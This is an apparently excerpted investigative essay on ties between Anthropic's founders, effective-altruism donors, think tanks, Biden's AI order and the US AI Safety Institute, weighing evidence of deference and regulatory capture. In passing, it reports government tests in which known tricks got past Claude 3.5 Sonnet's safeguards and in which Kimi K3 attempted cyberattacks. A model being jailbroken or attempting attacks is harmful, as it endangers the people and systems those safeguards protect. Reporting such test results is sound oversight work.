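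Commenters disagreed about almost all of it. Several thought it absurd for Karnofsky's wife to say that she was no expert. One quoted the couple's 2017 wedding website, which described both as excited about effective altruism. Others called that a low blow and were told that people who run a frontier AI company should expect such scrutiny. Defenders said that the pledges were more than ten years old, that the movement had changed since, and that someone can share its aims without belonging to its social scene. One of them pointed out that the whole dispute was about 44 quoted words in an article that described the ties accurately.

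An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist, and knew many colleagues who did too, gave perhaps the most useful answer. The employee thought the movement influenced Anthropic far more than almost any other large company, though far less than organisations that belong to the movement. The employee considered the two quotations "pretty misleading" in isolation, but thought a journalist looking for damaging remarks puts anyone in a difficult position.

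In a later interview, Daniela Amodei compared her position to overlapping with a political ideology without having a political affiliation. That answer is more candid than the one she gave Wired, and it fits what is known about her. Her earlier answer may have been literally true, since nobody can disprove a claim about how she identifies, but it could mislead readers who didn't know whom she had married.

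The dispute is also a small test of deference, because many EA Forum users have friends at Anthropic or hope to work there. If such ties reliably made people lenient, these users would probably have excused the company's leaders, but many criticized them. The test is flawed, though, because Anthropic had offended these users by seeming to disown them, so their anger may have come as much from hurt loyalty as from strict standards.

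One commenter suggested that real deference could mean people in the movement criticising Anthropic too gently and OpenAI too harshly, or shaping policy proposals to suit Anthropic. They might also keep quiet because their funders had money in the company, even if those funders would not have minded the criticism. The commenter gave no instances of these risks, but each is specific enough to check.

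### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president and chairperson of the board. It doesn't mention that they are brother and sister or that she is married to Karnofsky. Securities rules require a company to describe family relationships among its directors and executives, and normally also a relative's job there if it pays more than $120,000. Both disclosures belong in the body of a prospectus, so the cover can't settle whether Anthropic told investors about Karnofsky's job.

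Reporters told the public about the Amodei siblings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on a draft filing, described the seven founders as a "close-knit" group, some of whom met more than a decade ago. The founders decide by majority how to vote a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Amodeis hold two of the seven founder votes.

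KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, also from Reuters, found a more consequential use of the family tie in how Anthropic chooses board nominees. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company's independent directors to choose them. Anthropic is exempt because the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls most of its board seats, and the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. She therefore helps choose candidates for the board that supervises her brother.

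The trust is supposed to provide an outside check. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described it as a team of experts who would help keep the founders ethical and would benefit only to a limited extent from the company's financial success. Anthropic likewise calls the trustees "financially disinterested" in its filing. This is a real safeguard against financial conflicts of interest, but a trustee who owns no shares can still find it awkward to remove a director whom friends admire.

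At the time of the Wired dispute, all three trustees had some link to effective altruism or its funders. Zach Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who still chairs the trust, had been a managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, which had long received GiveWell money. A commenter on the EA Forum objected to counting Bahl, who had worked in global health since before the movement existed, and noted that a charity with Catholic donors isn't necessarily Catholic. The objection is fair, and a similar one applies to Shah, since having worked at GiveWell doesn't make him close to Karnofsky. The links show that Anthropic picked its overseers from a fairly small circle, but they aren't evidence that the trustees have been lenient.

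### From the founders to a reporter or an official

All these ties connect Anthropic's founders to donors, relatives, trustees and friends. Explaining deference by reporters, analysts and officials requires at least one further link. Karnofsky's years in a house with Dario Amodei may well explain why Karnofsky trusts him, but they can't explain why a reporter who has met neither man would trust him.

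Critics often link someone to Anthropic by describing them as funded by people close to the company. This proves little about deference because the description can fit so many people. Suppose a grant-maker run by the husband of a lab's president funds 200 organisations with 15 employees each. All 3,000 employees would work for a group funded by the president's husband, whether they praise the lab, campaign against it or study malaria, so the description can't predict which of them will defer to the lab.

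The next step is to find people who have a tie to the founders and also make decisions that affect the company. The public record has three kinds of case. Christiano, one of the 2017 housemates, later took a post at the US government's AI safety institute. Open Philanthropy gave grants to policy organisations, some of which paid for people to work in or near government. Donors from the same circle have also paid for journalism about AI. In each case, someone could have passed on the trust that friends have in the founders, but showing that this happened requires separate evidence about that person's work.

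The founders' departure from OpenAI offers one way to test whether personal ties affected trust in the labs. Most of the ties described here were to people at OpenAI before the departure and at Anthropic afterwards. If someone's trust depended on those people, they should have become warmer toward Anthropic and cooler toward OpenAI from about 2021. A person who simply liked labs that talk about safety had no reason to change as long as both companies kept making similar promises.

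Even a clear shift in trust from OpenAI to Anthropic would not show that personal ties caused it, because a well-informed stranger might have made the same shift after concluding that OpenAI had lost some of its most safety-minded staff. Moskovitz's move from funding OpenAI to investing in Anthropic, for example, could reflect loyalty to friends, a judgement about which lab was safer, or both. Telling these apart would require knowing how he or his advisers responded when Anthropic did something they would have criticised at OpenAI.

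## Think tanks, funded fellows and Biden's AI policy

Besides backing OpenAI, Open Philanthropy paid for people to study AI policy and to work in the offices that make it. Most of the money that critics discuss went to three organisations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks. RAND is a much older and larger research organisation that works mostly for the US government.

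| Organisation | Money from Open Philanthropy or its main donors | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $97 million | 2019–2021 |
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million, then $11.8 million | 2022 class of fellows, then 2023 |
| RAND | $16 million for work on AI risk | 2023 |

The CSET figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which reports that Open Philanthropy provided almost all of the think tank's funding at the time. The same newspaper's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* gives the figures for Horizon. The RAND figure comes from a letter in which Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, questioned RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND takes in hundreds of millions of dollars a year,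 so the grant mattered far more to its AI work than to RAND as a whole.

The three organisations also share people. Matheny was CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and then took over RAND. He also sat on Horizon's board, according to Cruz's letter. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he helped launch CSET after a few months as a contractor at OpenAI (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). He got the idea for Horizon while hiring for CSET, where he found that people who understood the technology rarely had the policy experience to get a job.

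A coordinated effort would produce these overlaps, but so would a small field with one dominant donor. If a single foundation pays for most of the jobs in a subject, most specialists will have held a job it paid for, whatever their views. The concentration still matters to anyone seeking independent advice. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, covered several new AI think tanks in the capital and reported that most had links to effective altruism, with funding from people like Moskovitz.

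### How Horizon chooses and places fellows

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the steps for people who will start work in 2027:

1. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, give references and do a short paid work test. They need to know a technology well but don't need policy experience.
2. From January to March, the successful applicants train part-time in how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers. They finish with a weekend in Washington, where they meet specialists.
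3. In April and May, fellows choose which offices or think tanks to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and prepares fellows for interviews, and the hosts decide whether to make an offer.
4. Fellows usually start in the summer. Horizon pays them, and the host directs all of their work.

Standard fellows receive a base salary of $130,000 for a year, up from $105,000 in 2023, and some stay for a second year. Junior fellows receive $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. Horizon says over 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, so the programme's effects may last well beyond the fellowship.

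Horizon can't tell fellows what to write in a senator's memo, but it does choose the fellows. If it preferred applicants who worry about AI catastrophes, its hosts would end up with more such people even if nobody gave an instruction. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions, had a "really hands-off relationship" with Open Philanthropy, and refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. Refusing such money should stop donors who want to direct fellows' work, but it does much less about donors who give because they already like the kind of people Horizon picks. Comparing the views of accepted and rejected applicants would help show how much selection matters.

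Politico brought the programme to wide attention in October 2023. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan to license AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

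Lazzaro went too far in calling the influence covert. Horizon's director discussed the funding on the record the following month, and Cruz's letter cites a page on Horizon's website that introduces its fellows. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) also went too far when it said Politico had found fellows in Democratic Senate offices, since Rounds and Young are Republicans.

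Critics also disagree about what the fellows achieved. Those quoted by Politico feared that a focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies now, while Cruz feared too many rules, written to protect the largest companies. The senators' actions give limited support to either account. In their May 2024 plan for AI, Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young called for at least $32 billion a year for research and development, left most rule-making to the committees, and did not propose licences for developers. If the fellows were there to win strict rules for frontier labs, they largely failed in the offices where they were best placed. Blumenthal did want licences, but he wrote his plan with Josh Hawley, a Republican who is not among the senators in Lazzaro's account.

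### Ben Buchanan's route into the White House

Ben Buchanan moved from CSET into government under a different arrangement, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and other levels of government. The employer can keep the person on its payroll while the agency repays some, all or none of the cost. Lazzaro writes that the act also covers fellows on Capitol Hill, though the House and Senate have their own rules for fellows paid by outside organisations.

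The Washington Examiner obtained documents on Buchanan's move through a freedom of information request and published its findings in April 2026. According to the newspaper, the documents show that Matheny used the act to hire Buchanan, then director of CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. They also show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and that the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

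The reimbursement weakens the most serious possible charge, that Open Philanthropy's grants paid for Buchanan's work for President Biden. Taxpayers covered his White House salary, whereas Horizon covers its fellows' salaries from donations. Open Philanthropy's money had still helped to build his career at CSET, and he could expect to go back to Georgetown.

The newspaper infers the link to Anthropic in several steps. Open Philanthropy, whose main donors had a stake in Anthropic, funded CSET, where Buchanan worked. In government, Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Early in 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. From this, the newspaper concludes that Matheny hired staff who "ultimately pushed for policies supported by Anthropic".

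That sentence is accurate, but it could leave readers thinking that Anthropic's wishes came first. Buchanan had already written about computing power as a lever of national policy in a CSET paper in August 2020, before Anthropic existed. In March 2021, a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Matheny was a commissioner. The policy therefore had supporters before Anthropic had a stake in it. CSET's funding may have helped the idea spread. That would mean a donor influenced policy, but not that the policy was a favour to a company founded later.

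Export controls are also a poor way to help one American lab against another. They limited Chinese competitors, which helped OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, and they cost the American chip maker Nvidia sales. The rule that the Trump administration rescinded was issued in January 2025, two and a half years after Matheny left the White House.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that President Trump had used the same act to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

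Safety-minded donors weren't the only ones with this kind of tie to the Biden White House. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture, indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Other staff there had similar arrangements. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies, so the source of Aidinoff's funding was more troubling than the source of Buchanan's.

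### RAND and the October 2023 executive order

RAND helped with Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny acknowledged this a few days before the signing, and a RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which deals with safety and security. The two accounts, both relayed in Cruz's letter, differ only on how much RAND wrote. The US government has long paid RAND for advice, which makes its involvement less unusual.

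Some of RAND's advice was public before the order. Matheny testified to the House Science Committee in June (*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), and Jeff Alstott, who ran RAND's centre for technology and security policy, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Cruz claims that the order contains all six of Alstott's recommendations, but he doesn't list them in his letter or identify the matching clauses.

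Even six matches would be weak evidence that RAND was decisive. Pirate Wires cites a Brookings finding that this was the longest executive order ever written, and a very long order is likely to include many of the proposals circulating at the time. A better test is whether anyone without these ties had asked for the same things.

| Provision in the order | Earlier support from others | Who had to comply |
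|---|---|---|
| Developers of very large models must report their training plans, security measures and test results | OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for licences in May 2023; seven companies promised the White House safety testing in July | Any company above the size threshold |
| Cloud companies must report foreign customers who train large models | A Trump order of January 2021 called for rules on identifying foreign cloud customers | Mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
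| Research that the government funds must use DNA suppliers that screen their orders | The US health department had published voluntary screening guidance in 2010 | Researchers with federal money, and their suppliers |
| NIST, the federal standards agency, must write guidelines for safe AI | A 2020 law had already told NIST to write a framework for AI risk | NIST |

All four provisions had earlier support from people or institutions outside Open Philanthropy's circle. RAND may still have influenced details such as what companies had to report and how soon. Drafters can have power over these even when everyone agrees on the general idea. Comparing successive drafts would show how much RAND changed.

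In April 2023 Open Philanthropy published a list of twelve tentative ideas for American AI policy by Luke Muehlhauser, one of its senior staff. The order partly matched several of them, since it required reports on testing and on the security of large models. Muehlhauser proposed licences for frontier models and large computing clusters, but the order required only reports. It also left out his proposals for security features in advanced chips, clearer liability for developers, and a way to shut down dangerous training runs quickly. People in Open Philanthropy's network were close to the drafting, yet the order was much milder than what the grant-maker wanted, perhaps partly because a president can do less by order than Congress can by law.

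When Tani asked about the grant-maker's funding of journalism, its communications director, Naina Bajekal, described its concern about AI's risks as "a common-sense view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". Her answer describes fairly well how broad the support for these provisions was, though it doesn't address the charge about RAND.

### A critical letter from the House Science Committee

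On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to the director of NIST, which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023), they worried that the institute might give grants to outside groups whose research would not be open or rigorous. They said findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by outside criticism. They asked for a briefing on how the institute would award money.

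Other press reports at the time connected the letter to a planned grant to RAND. Nextgov named no recipient in its account of the letter, so the plan remains an allegation. The members' general complaint doesn't depend on the plan, because researchers who mostly cite, review and fund one another can share a mistake without noticing, even if none of them has social ties to Anthropic.

The letter is also evidence that hosting a fellow did not stop a committee from asking hard questions. Two months earlier, Lazzaro had listed the House Science Committee among the fellows' hosts, along with the Senate Commerce Committee, on which Cruz was the senior Republican. Both committees later produced sharp criticism of the network that paid for the fellowships. Cruz's criticism may mean little, because the fellow could have worked for the Democratic staff. The House letter is better evidence because the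 leaders of both parties on the committee signed it.

### The think-tank heads on Anthropic's trust

RAND had a more direct tie to Anthropic than a shared donor. In September 2023, Anthropic named Matheny, RAND's chief executive, as one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board. He therefore helped oversee an AI company while RAND was advising the White House on rules for AI companies.

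Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that carries a right to elect directors but no claim on profits. Under the original design, it would choose one of five directors at first and a majority later. Trustees serve one-year terms and pick their own successors. Because the board can replace the chief executive, the trustees have considerable but indirect power. They can't order Anthropic to delay a model, and the 2023 design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

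Three heads of think tanks have served:

| Trustee | Think tank | On the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | RAND | September to December 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | From June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | From January 2026 |

Cruz's letter is wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, since its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The letter is also wrong to describe Matheny as a trustee in September 2024. Anthropic says he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. But that reason supports part of the critics' case. If RAND's policy work could conflict with a seat on the trust in December, it could also have done so in October, when Biden's AI order was nearly finished.

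Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so Matheny did not stand to profit from a favourable rule, but he did have a conflict of loyalty. Someone who has agreed to help a company keep its promises may come to want it to succeed, and may hear its side of a policy dispute first. RAND could have reduced the problem by keeping him out of its advice on the order. Cruz requested RAND's records of who worked on the drafts, which would show whether it did.

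Fontaine and Cuéllar joined the trust after Biden had left office, so their seats cannot explain his AI policy, but they do raise a question about their think tanks' later work. An analyst at CNAS or Carnegie could find it awkward to criticise Anthropic, even if her president says nothing, because he helps to oversee the company. A recusal that covered only his own writing would not solve this, because he would still have a say in her budget and promotion. A reasonable test would be to compare what each think tank published about Anthropic and OpenAI before and after its president joined the trust, since the dates are known. Carnegie has also hosted Horizon fellows, according to Binghamton University, but neither tie depends on the other, so having both is not evidence of a plan.

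### Whether the order favoured Anthropic

The strongest suspicion about Matheny concerns those weeks in autumn 2023, so it matters whether the order gave Anthropic an advantage. The order's main reporting rule applied to any company that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about a fifth of that. The rule was therefore aimed at the next generation of models, which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all hoped to build.

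Cruz argues that the order protected established companies. Fixed costs can do that, because a large company spreads them over more revenue. But this rule exempted anyone below the threshold, including nearly every start-up. Of the companies likely to cross it, Anthropic was much smaller than Google or Meta in 2023, so a fixed cost would have taken a larger share of its revenue than of theirs.

Anthropic may have gained in subtler ways. It had already built teams to test for dangerous capabilities, so a requirement to report such tests would have meant less extra work for it than for a company that had done no testing. The order also supported Anthropic's message that frontier models need special care, which could have helped it with cautious customers. However, OpenAI and Google had signed the same testing promises in July and were running their own tests. Meta probably had the most to lose,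 because the order also began a review of the risks of models that anyone can download, and Meta was the leading American developer of such models.

RAND also had a tie to OpenAI. According to Cruz's letter, Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. If RAND had wanted to please the labs its people were close to, it would have had reason to please both rivals. The same difficulty arises with patent examiners, who favoured several possible employers at once. The lack of a special advantage for Anthropic is good evidence that RAND didn't favour Anthropic alone, but it can't rule out that RAND's advisers trusted the whole group of safety-minded labs too much.

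The order's omissions might reflect that broader kind of deference. It relied on companies to run their own tests and report the results, and the reporting rule did not require outside testers or let officials stop a release. An official who distrusted the labs would probably have wanted both. But the rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents gather information from industry, and using it to block a product would have risked a lawsuit. The safety network is also harder to blame for these omissions because Muehlhauser's list included licences and independent testing, both stricter on Anthropic than anything in the order.

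President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

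## The US safety institute and the officials Anthropic hired

The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the Biden order that gave it most of its work. The Trump administration has renamed it twice but still has it test models from Anthropic and its rivals. Deference at the institute could do harm, because few other officials have the skill to check a company's claims about its models. Paul Christiano came to the institute from Anthropic's trust, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later took a job at the company. In 2026 the government picked a former Anthropic researcher, Collin Burns, to lead the institute and replaced him within days.

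### Paul Christiano and the objections at NIST

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Christiano the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. He had relevant experience from OpenAI, where he did pioneering work on a now standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and from starting the testing project that became METR, an independent evaluator.

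The government's announcement left out the new head of testing's ties to Anthropic, one of the companies he would test. Christiano had shared a house with Dario Amodei in 2017. He had also been one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and gave up the seat that April to take the government job. Anthropic disclosed this on its website.

Under federal ethics rules, an official who was a trustee of an organisation within the past year should generally stay out of specific matters involving it if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. For Christiano, that year ran until April 2025. The announcement mentions neither a recusal nor an authorisation. Records of either would show how the institute handled the conflict.

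The reported objections at NIST, the institute's parent agency, were about his beliefs. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future, could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that the agency had rushed him through hiring without telling anyone. After the appointment became official, Ars Technica found no NIST staff publicly saying they might leave, and it could not establish whether anyone had resigned.

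Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for work that Biden's order required, such as assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI. Kaushik also sympathised with the staff at NIST. The agency is known for careful measurement, and its scientists now had to help build tests for hypothetical dangers.

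The staff seem to have feared that Christiano would take catastrophic risk too seriously, which is almost the opposite of going easy on a lab. A scientist who fears what advanced models could do has good reason to search hard for dangerous abilities in any company's models, including Anthropic's. His friendships might still make him readier to believe Anthropic when it claims to have fixed a problem. One could test this by comparing his internal advice on Anthropic with his advice on a company where he had no friends or history.

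OpenAI is not such a company. Christiano worked there from 2017 to 2021. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board while he was still a senior technical adviser at the institute. He also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. The foundation said he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

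This broad recusal protects Anthropic and Google, because he would otherwise help judge their models while governing a competitor. It also keeps him from doing the work the government hired him to do. The appointment counts against the suspicion that he served Anthropic's interests at the institute, since his strongest formal tie is now to Anthropic's main rival.

### The 2024 testing agreements and Elizabeth Kelly

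On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind and described the same terms for both companies. The institute would get access to major new models before and after release, do research with each company on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with the British institute.

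Kelly ran the institute at the time. She had been an economic policy adviser to President Biden, and an administration official told TIME that she had been involved in his AI order from the beginning. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025) says she oversaw both agreements and left the institute on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office. She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to a Concordia biography, which gives no start date.

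The date Kelly started at Anthropic matters less than when they first discussed a job. An official has an obvious conflict of interest if she discusses a job with a company while negotiating with it, and much less of one if she starts looking after her party has lost an election. Kelly's institute announced the agreements about ten weeks before the election and more than five months before she left, and there is no evidence in these sources that Anthropic had approached her by then.

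The announced terms were the same for Anthropic and OpenAI, which is some evidence that Kelly wasn't courting Anthropic. But the two memoranda could differ in details that the announcement left out, and she might have hoped for offers from both companies, much as patent examiners were lenient toward several firms that might hire them. The institute's published test results are stronger evidence that its officials weren't trying to please Anthropic. Late in 2024, the institute and its British counterpart released joint tests of one model from each company. They reported that publicly known tricks got past the built-in safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases.

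Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the institute expanded its testing agreements to Google, Microsoft and xAI under a new director, Chris Fall, whose background was in government science. Since Fall, a Trump appointee, wanted similar agreements with companies outside the effective altruist circle, personal ties aren't needed to explain why Kelly wanted them with Anthropic and OpenAI. Those ties could have affected the order in which the companies signed. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly supported government testing, so they may just have been the most willing.

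### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to lead the institute. Within days it chose Fall instead. Published accounts differ on whether Burns had already taken office and who removed him.

Mitchell (2026) reported in the conservative Daily Signal, in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department changed its mind while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), the Washington Post reported that he started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, follows the Post's account in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

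| Account | Had Burns started? | Who removed him? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 23 April | He was still "in the onboarding process" | The Commerce Department | Unnamed sources and a department official |
| Washington Post, excerpted by Slashdot | Yes, he worked from Monday to Thursday | The White House | People who spoke anonymously |
| Khanna, 13 August | Yes, he was "four days into his tenure" | The White House | Press reports, including the Post's |
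| Associated Press, 8 November | Yes, he was "hired and then fired within days" | Not stated | Not stated |

These accounts may conflict less than they seem. New federal employees often spend their first days on paperwork and security checks, so Burns could have begun work on Monday and still been in onboarding on Thursday. According to a note under Mitchell's article, an earlier version had him leaving the institute, which would make sense only if he had joined it. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) repeated the onboarding account in July.

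More sources support the Post's version, but some of them rely on the Post and so add little independent confirmation. Still, the Post's account is the most specific, and Burns had probably started. It is harder to tell whether the White House or the department made the decision. If the department had just lost an argument with the White House, it would have reason to present the change as its own choice.

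The Post's sources said officials were concerned that Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration. Transformer also attributes the removal partly to hostility toward the company. The Commerce official who spoke to Mitchell thanked Burns and gave no reason except wanting to go in a different direction.

Burns lost the job because of his tie to Anthropic, if the sources are right. But some officials at Commerce had been willing to hire him two months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company, which suggests that they valued his expertise, his connections or both. Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, was still head of AI safety in July, so the objection seems to have been to putting someone who had just left Anthropic in charge, rather than to employing anyone with ties to the company. Burns left before he could make any decision about Anthropic, so we can't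 tell whether he would have been lenient.

### The institute without a director

Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, which a Commerce spokesman confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV. Khanna's letter cites public reporting that the White House had forced out both Fall and Burns, but Axios and NDTV describe Fall's departure as a resignation. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since.

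In June, administration officials had already told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible. OpenAI had called for a stronger institute a week earlier. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised the institute's "high-quality research" that month and argued that testing would become more important (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*).

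The pause was only partial at first. In July the American and British institutes released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. Khanna complained that the American institute no longer published what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The Associated Press reported that by 8 November the American institute had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head.

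Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. Some critics fear that political appointees could now soften findings to suit the tech industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money.

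Political control could make the institute defer to labs even if nobody there had a friend at one. Some of that control comes through official policy. When the Trump administration first renamed the institute, the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to guard American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That task makes the institute a defender of the companies it tests, Meta and xAI as much as Anthropic.

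The silence also makes favouritism harder to detect. Transformer compared the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The American testers may have found nothing, or the companies may have omitted the testers' findings. Either way, nothing in the documents suggests that the American institute treated the two companies differently.

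### Where Biden's officials went

Kelly was one of many Biden officials who moved to AI companies. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes corporate influence in government, began publishing a list of them in August 2026. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had 98 names on 3 August. Nine days later, Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100 and gave figures for four companies:

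| Company | Former senior Biden officials | Where they had worked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | Commerce, Defense, Justice, Treasury, White House |
| Anthropic | 14 | Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, State, White House |
| Meta | 9 | State, White House |
| Palantir | 3 | Defense and Homeland Security, for the two it names |

To build the list, the group's researchers searched for people from Biden's executive branch who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority from job titles and duties, and checked work histories against professional biographies and government records. Besides AI developers, they counted chip makers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies and investors as AI companies if AI was central to the business.

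The count relies on targeted searches, so it is probably more complete for famous companies than for obscure ones. It covers only one administration, because the group wants to keep these people out of AI policy jobs under the next Democratic president. It therefore leaves out Republicans, as well as people like Burns who moved from a lab into government.

Even so, the count is strong evidence that hiring former officials is not unique to Anthropic. OpenAI hired about 50% more of them than Anthropic did, and more than half of the people on the list went to companies other than these four. Unusually many candidates were also available, because Biden's political appointees lost their jobs when he left office in January 2025, just as AI companies were expanding in Washington.

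Raw totals do not adjust for company size, however. If Anthropic had fewer than about 64% as many employees as OpenAI, its 14 hires would represent a higher rate than OpenAI's 22. Meta is far larger than either, so its nine hires are a very low rate, though it had built up a large policy staff long before Biden left office. OpenAI is also an imperfect comparison because it too began as a safety project, so someone could still argue that labs with a history of safety promises attract more officials than ordinary technology companies do. Comparing the share of each company's policy staff who came from government would test that.

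The jobs that former officials take at AI labs suggest more ordinary motives for hiring them. Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, now runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Both companies want to sell to government agencies, and former officials know how those agencies buy.

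Anthropic's other hires include Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, all former staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy in the White House. Chhabra was a senior technology official there and worked on restricting chip exports to China. The restrictions also helped Anthropic's American rivals, so his later job is weak evidence that he favoured Anthropic in office. A decision that helped Anthropic at OpenAI's expense would be much stronger evidence, but the Revolving Door Project reports no such decision by any of the three.

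Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former judge who co-led a working group that advised California on rules for frontier AI. Anthropic announced that he had stepped down from its trust to join the company. San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) dates the news to August. A trustee's independence is easier to trust if he has no prospect of a job at the company. Cuéllar may not have considered one until shortly before he left, but Anthropic could remove the doubt for future trustees by barring them from working for the company for a year or two after they step down.

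### Republican appointments and the charge of regulatory capture

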